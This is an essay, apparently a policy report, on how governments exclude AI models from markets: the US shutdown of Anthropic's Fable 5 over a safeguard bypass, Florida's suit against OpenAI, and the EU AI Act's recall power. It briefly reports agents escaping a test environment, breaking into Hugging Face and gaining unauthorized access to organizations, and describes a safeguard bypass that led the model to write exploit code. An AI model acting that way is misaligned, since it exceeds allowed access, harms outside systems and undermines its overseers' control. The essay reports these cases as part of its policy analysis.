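The threat therefore failed, and the exclusion itself produced the concessions. Anthropic had some reason to doubt that the government would act, because no government had used export controls against a commercial AI model and the president had disclaimed licensing ten days before. The demand was also badly designed, at least as Anthropic's side describes it. Nobody can build and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models, which was also the penalty for refusing. This gave the company little reason to comply.

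### How serious the bypass was

Officials said they feared espionage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Fox Business reported that the bypass gave users access to the restricted model's full hacking abilities. If so, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have used a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

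Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed no special capabilities. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

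Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask.

These tests are good evidence about what Amazon found, but they cannot rule out that a more patient person using the same method would have got further. The government has not published a technical case that would settle the question. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and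 agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported their view fairly, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency shutdown.

Officials may have had other motives. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two rival explanations. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the administration was continuing an older quarrel over military use of Anthropic's models. Sacks denied any link to that quarrel. The uncertainty matters for enforcement because a company that suspects a hidden grievance cannot know whether fixing the stated problem will be enough.

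### A doubtful legal power

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation aimed at military intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says those grounds had never supported a license requirement covering every foreign person worldwide.

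The main legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's parameters or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked it.

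*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, considers a possible government reply. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, so access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because, under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backward from the program to its source code.

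Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to block. Anthropic had complied within hours, under a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so it would have had to challenge the order while already shut out of the market. By contrast, when Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020, courts stopped him before the ban took effect.

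Anthropic also had a lot to lose by fighting the order. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration or the risk of another shutdown could have obstructed the sale. A foreign regulator, by contrast, can usually threaten only a company's sales in its own country.

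### What Anthropic conceded

Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the talks, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government released it first because it could choose the users by name. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, stayed offline until 1 July.

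Anthropic's concessions mixed new measures with things it was already doing:

| Concession | How much was new |
|---|---|
| A classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | New, though Fable 5 already had other classifiers |
| More refusals of harmless requests | A side effect of the new classifier; Fable 5 already refused some at launch |
| Early government access to models and safeguards | Mostly old; Anthropic promised to expand it and assign staff to help the testers |
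| Fast reports to the government on serious bypasses and misuse | Partly new; the two sides already shared test results and known weaknesses |
| Dedicated teams and computing power for joint research | Mostly new, but Anthropic gave no amounts |
| A shared scale for judging how serious a bypass is | New, but voluntary and still a draft |

The classifier was the clearest change to the product. Its 99% success rate applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. It also inconvenienced ordinary programmers. At launch, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without handing anything to the older model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often, but did not say how much more. Users soon complained of restricted coding tasks and blocked questions about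 basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Early access was the least new of Anthropic's promises. A 2024 agreement gave the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to the company's major models before and after their release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). By September 2025, government testers were examining unfinished safeguards and versions of models with no protections, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Their attacks had already led the company to rebuild part of its defenses. Anthropic acknowledged that its 2026 commitments drew partly on this earlier work.

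The government gained a more formal hold over future releases. Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had tested its models with the government voluntarily before June, but it now risked another shutdown if it stopped.

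By September Anthropic had replaced both models. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had chosen that limit itself before the order, so the limit does not show that the concessions lasted.

### OpenAI held back without an order

The order may have had more effect on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. At the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and delayed the public launch until July. OpenAI complied even though it was under no export control order and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "optimal".

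A list of bans leaves out this kind of success. The government had just shut down a competitor's best product in one evening, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as a threat. It may have wanted to cooperate anyway, since it shares some of the government's concerns about hacking.

Officials encouraged other developers to draw the same lesson. One told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The executive order had promised no mandatory licensing, but a developer that expects a shutdown if it skips the review will behave much as if it needed a license.

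### Costs to defenders and allies

The people who lost Mythos 5 were mostly using it to protect computer systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, security experts said in an open letter that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. The letter began with about 80 signatures and had nearly 150 within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized the letter and feared that American developers would stop building tools for finding and fixing software flaws.

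Allies had to wait longer than American institutions. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners. In Scientific American, Peter Swire argued that the United States harms its own security if its allies' critical infrastructure is poorly defended.

The experts warned about what could happen and did not count attacks that Mythos 5 would have prevented. The immediate damage was probably limited. Customers had only three days to come to rely on the new models, even less time than Italy's ChatGPT users had, and Anthropic's other models stayed online.

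The political damage may last longer. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the shutdown "another wake-up call", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a single option. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said others could unplug infrastructure they controlled.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, likens the reaction to the one after Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013. Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time and recalls that distrust of American technology companies outlasted the reforms that followed. Europe was already worried about depending on American AI before the order. Earlier in June, the EU had launched a program to reduce its reliance on foreign technology, according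 to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The order gave supporters of that program a vivid example, but it is too early to say whether it will lead governments to spend more.

### Whether the order helped Z.ai

Z.ai (also called Zhipu), a Chinese developer, opened its GLM-5.2 model to subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order. Its launch announcement referred to "moments when some cutting-edge models suddenly become unavailable" and gave the launch time as 17:21, according to *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (GMT8 Press, 2026). In Beijing time, 17:21 was exactly 12 hours after Anthropic received Lutnick's letter. The model's documentation promised "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that Z.ai released the parameters for anyone to download on 16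 June.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this launch as a response to the order. It says the same of an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a day later, and of one from Sakana, a Japanese company that advertised freedom from export controls. The order probably did prompt the advertising, but it is much less likely to be the reason the models exist. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, and no company can train a model that size overnight.

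Z.ai may have moved its announcement forward. It published no benchmark results at first, and subscribers got the model three days before the parameters could be downloaded, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) and Willison. This would be consistent with a company rushing to take advantage of a rival's bad news, but developers also release models in stages for ordinary reasons.

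Investors thought Z.ai would benefit. Its shares closed up about 33% on Monday 15 June, after JPMorgan and Bank of America raised their bets on the company, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026). But traders were also reacting to GLM-5.2 itself, and the shares were already soaring. They had risen nearly 820% since January, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. Even if that figure includes all of Monday's jump, they had gained about 590% before it.

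A rise in the share price is also not evidence that Fable 5's customers moved to GLM-5.2. They could still use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which took much less effort than installing a huge Chinese model. Chinese open-weight models had been gaining users since late 2024, so even a jump in their use that June would not show how much the order contributed. The order did give Z.ai a better sales argument for a model that customers can download and keep.

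### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Earlier in 2026, the US government had used exclusion to push Anthropic in the opposite direction. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it did not want its models used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Accounts differ on whether this happened in February or March. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, the government had previously used the label only for foreign adversaries, never for an American company.

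This exclusion had not worked by the summer. Anthropic was contesting the label in court in mid-June, and none of the commitments it made to regain Fable 5 loosened its limits on military use. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had turned to other suppliers. In May it expanded agreements for its classified networks with eight companies, leaving Anthropic out, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*.

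The model of the threat suggests why Anthropic resisted the Pentagon but settled with the Commerce Department in less than three weeks. The Pentagon controlled one group of customers, while the June order stopped worldwide sales of Anthropic's best models. A stricter classifier was also an easier concession than giving up limits on weapons and surveillance. The classifier annoyed some programmers but suited a company that markets itself as unusually careful. Dropping the limits would have damaged that reputation, perhaps with its staff as well as its customers.

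The two disputes also show that a government can use exclusion to weaken safeguards as well as to strengthen them. The same administration used it to demand looser safeguards and then, a few months later in June, tighter ones. Developers elsewhere may reasonably wonder which demand will come next. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictability confuses markets and harms investors.

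### A legal test for blocking a model

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials should be able to stop unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That month, Amodei had also endorsed mandatory pre-release testing modeled on American drug regulation.

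In October, Politico published an Anthropic draft bill on blocking AI models. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under the draft's court test, a developer could sell its model until the government proved extreme danger, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. The June order would probably have failed this test. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, officials would have struggled to show that Fable 5 added a catastrophic risk, let alone an imminent one.

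Such a law would protect developers from a shutdown based on a few phone calls and evidence they had not seen. It would also weaken the threat of exclusion for most safety rules. A developer that skipped a required test or left a moderate flaw unfixed would know that the government could not take its model off the market, and would face only whatever lesser penalties the law provided. But when officials had evidence of an imminent catastrophe, a court order would have a much stronger legal basis than Lutnick's letter did.

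## US states and companies that withdraw

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Florida has about 23 million people, and OpenAI could withdraw from the state and still serve the rest of the United States. A jurisdiction of that size risks a company leaving instead of complying. Pornhub left most of the American South when states required it to check visitors' ages, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers.

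### Florida's request against OpenAI

The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed in June. The state accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and releasing it without proper safeguards, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. A temporary injunction would bind the company while the case continued. The table compares the main demands, as described in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), with what OpenAI was already doing.

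| Florida's demand | Could OpenAI limit the change to Florida? | What OpenAI was already doing |
|---|---|---|
| Develop no new models without independent safeguards | No, because it develops each model for customers everywhere | It had paused training of its most capable models |
| Keep minors off ChatGPT | Yes, with location and age checks | It had launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August |
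| Limit human-like features, such as first-person language and prolonging conversations | Probably, with a separate version | Unclear |
| Collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent | Yes | Unclear |

None of these demands would formally ban ChatGPT, but Scribner (2026) points out in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that OpenAI might have to change the chatbot in Florida or stop offering some services there. A chatbot that never says "I" would have to answer many ordinary questions differently. OpenAI might decide that maintaining such a version for one state was not worth the effort.

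The demand about new models is the most ambitious and the hardest to describe as market exclusion. If OpenAI stopped serving Floridians, it would still be developing models in California. A county circuit court would in effect set terms for a product people use worldwide.

Florida's argument relies heavily on the AI industry's own warnings. In its motion, the state cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees supporting enforced slowdowns if necessary. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or safety. Florida also argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed outside restraint and asked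 the government to "tie them to the mast".

OpenAI replied that it would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The objection is reasonable, since a company can support a general slowdown and still refuse to stop while its rivals continue. But it doesn't apply to the complaints about children, which OpenAI could address on its own.

Fines may worry OpenAI more than losing the Florida market. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court found 100,000 violations, the maximum fine would be $1 billion. OpenAI could avoid future violations by leaving the state, but it would still owe penalties for past ones.

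The latest reported ruling decided only which court would hear the case. OpenAI had moved the suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The company argued that the suit raised federal questions because part of it alleges violations of the federal children's online privacy law. The federal court sent the suit back to state court in September, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). It held that "complete preemption", which turns a state claim into a federal one, did not apply. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims. The ruling came before Florida requested an injunction, so it is little guide to whether the state will get one.

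### Legal limits on states

The First Amendment is probably the largest obstacle to Florida's demands on OpenAI. The demand that OpenAI stop misleading customers has the best chance, because the Constitution doesn't protect deceptive advertising. A rule against first-person language is much more vulnerable, since it would dictate how ChatGPT words its answers. Keeping all minors off ChatGPT would also cut them off from a lot of lawful information.

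In June 2025, the Supreme Court made some age rules easier to defend. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, the test the TikTok law had passed five months earlier. But the Texas law covers sexual material that states may lawfully keep from children, so the ruling doesn't establish that a state can ban children from a general-purpose chatbot that also helps with homework.

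Uthmeier's earlier attempt to restrict Snapchat, a messaging app, shows how uncertain the law in this area is. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to order the company to obey Florida's social media age limits, finding the law likely unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). Florida appealed (Minsky, *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court*, 2025). In November 2025 the federal appeals court let the state enforce the law while a related case brought by technology trade groups continued.

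Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots. The question has arisen again in private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If state judges agreed, they would probably reject Florida's claim of strict liability, which usually depends on a defective product. xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools may produce a clearer answer on speech.

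Under the Constitution's commerce clause, states may not favor local businesses over outside ones, and a court can strike down a neutral rule if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. By analogy, Florida can probably set conditions on the chatbots that companies offer to Floridians. Its demand to control model development is harder to defend, because California's law covered only pork sold in California and left farmers free to raise pigs for other markets.

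Federal preemption could remove the states' power. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force still has to persuade judges. When Florida filed its request in September 2026, Scribner still described preemption as a possibility for some state rules.

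Trump's position also divides Republicans. Byron Donalds, whom Trump backed to be Florida's next governor, said on the day of the June lawsuit that states should lead on AI rules, according to Latin Times' *Trump Says He Would Endorse Florida Congressman Byron Donalds for*. A company that hopes for federal protection from state rules has a reason to delay complying with them, but that protection is less certain because both parties support protecting children.

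### Pornhub and age verification

In January 2023, Louisiana became the first state to enforce an age-verification law for pornographic websites. Pornhub, one of the largest such sites, complied. Louisiana residents could already prove their age with a digital driver's license, but Pornhub's owner, Aylo, says traffic there fell by about 80%. Many adults evidently chose to use another site rather than link an identity document to their viewing.

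Pornhub then changed its approach, geoblocking Utah when the state's law took effect in May 2023 and Texas in March 2024. By early 2025 it had left 17 states. Aylo said that collecting identity documents put users' privacy at risk, and that phones and computers should check ages instead. Checking ages on devices would also have moved much of the cost to companies such as Apple and Google.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) measured what users did next, using Google Trends, as the Italian studies did. For each state with a new law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of states without such a law. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed the state's searches before the law. They then estimated the law's effect from the gap that opened between the state and its synthetic control afterward.

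The researchers registered their plan before doing the analysis, which made it harder to pick a method that gave a striking result. They also reran the analysis with thousands of combinations of reasonable choices, such as different time periods and comparison states. Their main estimates cover the three months after the laws:

- Searches for Pornhub, which they treat as the largest complying site, fell by 51%.
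- Searches for XVideos, the largest site that did not comply, rose by 48.1%.
- Searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%.

The first two percentages do not cancel out, because the two sites started with different numbers of searches. If a state had 100 searches for Pornhub and 60 for XVideos, Pornhub would lose 51 and XVideos would gain about 29, leaving about 22 fewer in total. Lang and colleagues thought that the laws had probably reduced pornography use overall, but that users adapted mainly by moving to sites that did not check ages.

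As in Italy, searches are an imperfect measure of use, since regular visitors often type an address or use a bookmark. Google Trends data also do not include users' ages, so the study cannot show whether the laws achieved their purpose of keeping children away from pornography. The fall in searches for Pornhub combines the effects of age verification and withdrawal, since the site verified ages in Louisiana but had withdrawn from most of the other states.

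Even so, the results weigh against relying on the largest company to set an example. The laws also applied to XVideos, but a Czech company runs it, and a state attorney general has less power over a foreign company that ignores letters. Enforcement against the most visible company gave its less compliant rival more customers. The same could happen with AI if a careful developer left a state and users moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

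This has already happened on a small scale. Illinois bars AI from providing mental-health treatment on its own, and the makers of Ash, a therapy chatbot, blocked users there in response. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash showed those users a message urging them to write to their legislators. The company complained that the law had shut out a specialized app while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but people in Illinois could indeed still talk to ChatGPT about their problems.

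### Meta's removal of news in Canada

In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which required the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. The law applied only to platforms that made news available, so on 1 August Meta began removing all news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, including links posted by ordinary users and articles from foreign outlets. It kept the rest of its business there.

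The Canadian government had estimated that Meta would owe about C$62 million a year. Meta could afford that, but it said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Other governments were also considering similar laws, and paying would have strengthened their case.

Google faced the same law but kept news in its search results. In November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, well below the government's estimate of C$172 million. A search engine that cannot find news is a much worse product, so Google had more to lose by removing news than Meta, which removed it and paid nothing. The payment was also a fixed sum, which limited what the precedent could cost Google.

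The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, studied the first year of Meta's Canadian news ban in *Old News, New Reality* (2024). It found that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Other social networks did not make up for the loss, and outlets' total social media engagement fell by 43%. Nearly a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. The group estimated that Canadians were seeing news 11 million fewer times a day on Facebook and Instagram.

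People often posted screenshots and summaries of articles in place of links, which gave a poorer view of the news. Many still said they got news from Facebook or Instagram, and only 22% of Canadians knew that Meta had removed it. Voters who do not notice a withdrawal are unlikely to press the company or the government to end it.

There is also some evidence that less reliable pages filled the gap. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that unreliable sources' share of the engagement it measured in Canada rose from 2.2% in the 90 days before the removal to 6.9% in the 90 days after, Reuters reported in April 2024. Part of the rise came from the loss of reliable outlets, which increases the unreliable share even if the remaining sources get no more attention than before. The figures therefore don't prove that Canadians read more falsehoods.

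Meta seems to have lost very little. Reuters reported that outside estimates of Canadians' use of Facebook had barely changed. Meta kept blocking news even after the government stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram and politicians condemned the company during the wildfires of August 2023, when evacuees could not share news links. In August 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested that his government might reconsider the law, but Meta was still blocking news at the end of that year.

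Meta had more success in Australia, where it blocked news for about a week in February 2021 and restored it after the government agreed to soften a similar bill. A company can thus threaten to withdraw, and the government has to decide whether to believe it.

### When a company prefers to leave

Withdrawal is a company's third option, which the model of the threat left out. If a government will certainly enforce its rule, and defying it would cost too much, the company does better by leaving when

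C + cost of the precedent > (1 − leakage) × V

V is again the yearly profit, and C is now a yearly cost too. Leakage helps the company because people who return through a VPN may still bring in money while the company can say it has left.

It matters a lot whether C is fixed or grows with the number of users. Suppose one state brings in $20 million a year and requires a safety filter that costs $30 million a year to run, no matter how many states the company uses it in. The company leaves. If five such states adopt the same rule, they bring in $100 million together and the filter still costs $30 million, so the company stays. Small jurisdictions can therefore gain a lot by copying one another when a rule requires a filter or a test.

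When other states copy a rule, this does much less to keep a company in the market if the rule itself drives users away. If Pornhub kept 20% of its profit by checking ages and 25% by leaving and letting people return through VPNs, it would leave whether one state or twenty had the rule. This may be why it did not return as more states adopted such rules. Florida's demands would impose both fixed costs and a loss of customers. An independent check of a new model is mostly a fixed cost, while a ban on minors loses OpenAI more customers with every state that adopts it.

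Withdrawal is also easier when a company can separate what it withdraws from the rest of its service. Meta could remove news and leave up personal posts such as family photographs, and Pornhub could block visitors from one state while serving neighboring states. AI developers can also hold back a single feature, and some have delayed launches in Europe. Withdrawing is harder where large businesses have built a model into their own products. A bank with offices in Florida and Georgia would not want an assistant that worked in only one of them, and might switch to a supplier that served both.

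## The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market

A developer can leave Florida and keep most of its American business, but leaving the European Union would mean giving up a market of about 450 million people. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to make developers withdraw AI models from all 27 member countries. The power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and is the most explicit legal threat of exclusion in these cases. By early December the Commission had mentioned the power publicly but not used it.

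### From information requests to recall

The AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

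Under the Act, developers do not need permission to release a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licensing the deployment of the most capable models, and possibly their development, so that a supervisor could refuse. The safety standards it proposed, such as risk assessment before release and monitoring afterward, resemble the Act's duties. The Commission can evaluate a model before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, but it will often act against a model that people already use.

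Only the Commission enforces these rules, through a department called the AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. A developer therefore doesn't face a different regulator in each country, as OpenAI did under privacy law in 2023. The Commission can take four steps:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
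2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access, including to source code. It can hire independent experts to do the testing, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.
3. Under Article 93, it can demand changes or exclude the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider for breaking the rules, for giving misleading answers or for refusing any of the earlier demands.

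The third step, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows three kinds of request. The Commission may ask the provider to meet its basic duties, such as documentation. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also reaches customers who already have the product. The provider of a hosted model can do both by switching off European accounts.

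The withdrawal clause sets no threshold beyond the words "necessary and appropriate", which apply to the whole article. Read literally, it would let the Commission demand a recall without evaluating the model first. But EU courts would probably expect the Commission to try milder measures first, because EU law requires official action to be proportionate.

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any of this. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. A binding offer would be a firmer concession than the letter Indonesia accepted from X over Grok.

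Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a provider withdraw a model, and a provider that refuses faces a fine. Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission order internet providers to block a model. So the EU's power of exclusion depends on the company switching off its own service, as OpenAI did in Italy. That power should work on a company with European staff, customers and bank accounts, but it would be much weaker against a developer with no business in Europe.

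### Fines and court-ordered suspension

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Other EU laws that apply to AI companies allow larger fines but provide different routes to market exclusion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Possible exclusion |
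|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Restriction, withdrawal or recall at the Commission's request |
| AI Act, prohibited uses | 7% or €35 million | Withdrawal of the AI system, mostly by national authorities |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | Temporary suspension by a national court |
| General Data Protection Regulation | 4% or €20 million | Limits on processing data, as in Italy |

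Whether a company fears the fine or the exclusion more depends on its profit margin. Suppose a developer turns over €20 billion a year worldwide, €4 billion of it in the EU. The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be €600 million. At a profit margin of 30%, that is six months of European profit, so a company that expected to keep selling for years might rather pay than withdraw its best model. At a margin of 10%, the fine is 18 months of European profit. Many AI developers have lost money while growing quickly, so they would judge the EU market by the profit they hope to make there later.

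The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, has its own procedure for suspending a service. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine and added it to the list of very large services that face the DSA's strictest duties. OpenAI had reported more than 159 million users in the EU, over a third of the population, according to BSS's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), and the threshold for the list is 45 million. OpenAI has four months to comply, so its new duties begin around the end of the year. They include assessing and reducing risks to minors, users' mental well-being and elections.

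The procedure for suspending a service is narrower than BSS suggests when it describes the ultimate penalty as a possible ban on operating in Europe. The Commission must first exhaust its other powers. The breach must still be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The Commission then gives interested parties at least 14 working days to comment and asks the regulator in the company's EU base, which for OpenAI is Ireland, to go to court. A judge can suspend access for four weeks and allow extensions. These conditions protect users' access to information, but they make suspension an unlikely response to a weak filter or a missing risk assessment, so Article 93 is the more realistic threat in most AI safety disputes.

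### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the AI Act, including the rules for high-risk uses, from August 2026 to December 2027 and for some products to August 2028. It left Article 93 unchanged. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Grok scandal broke out 11 months before that date, so the ban did not apply to it.

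Models already on sale before August 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2027, according to Dawn (2025). This extension matters less each month because developers replace their models quickly.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, which covered safety, security, copyright and transparency.

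The most direct public threat came on 11 September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents entered or misused outside computer systems. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

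The Commission then concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked for more detail, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

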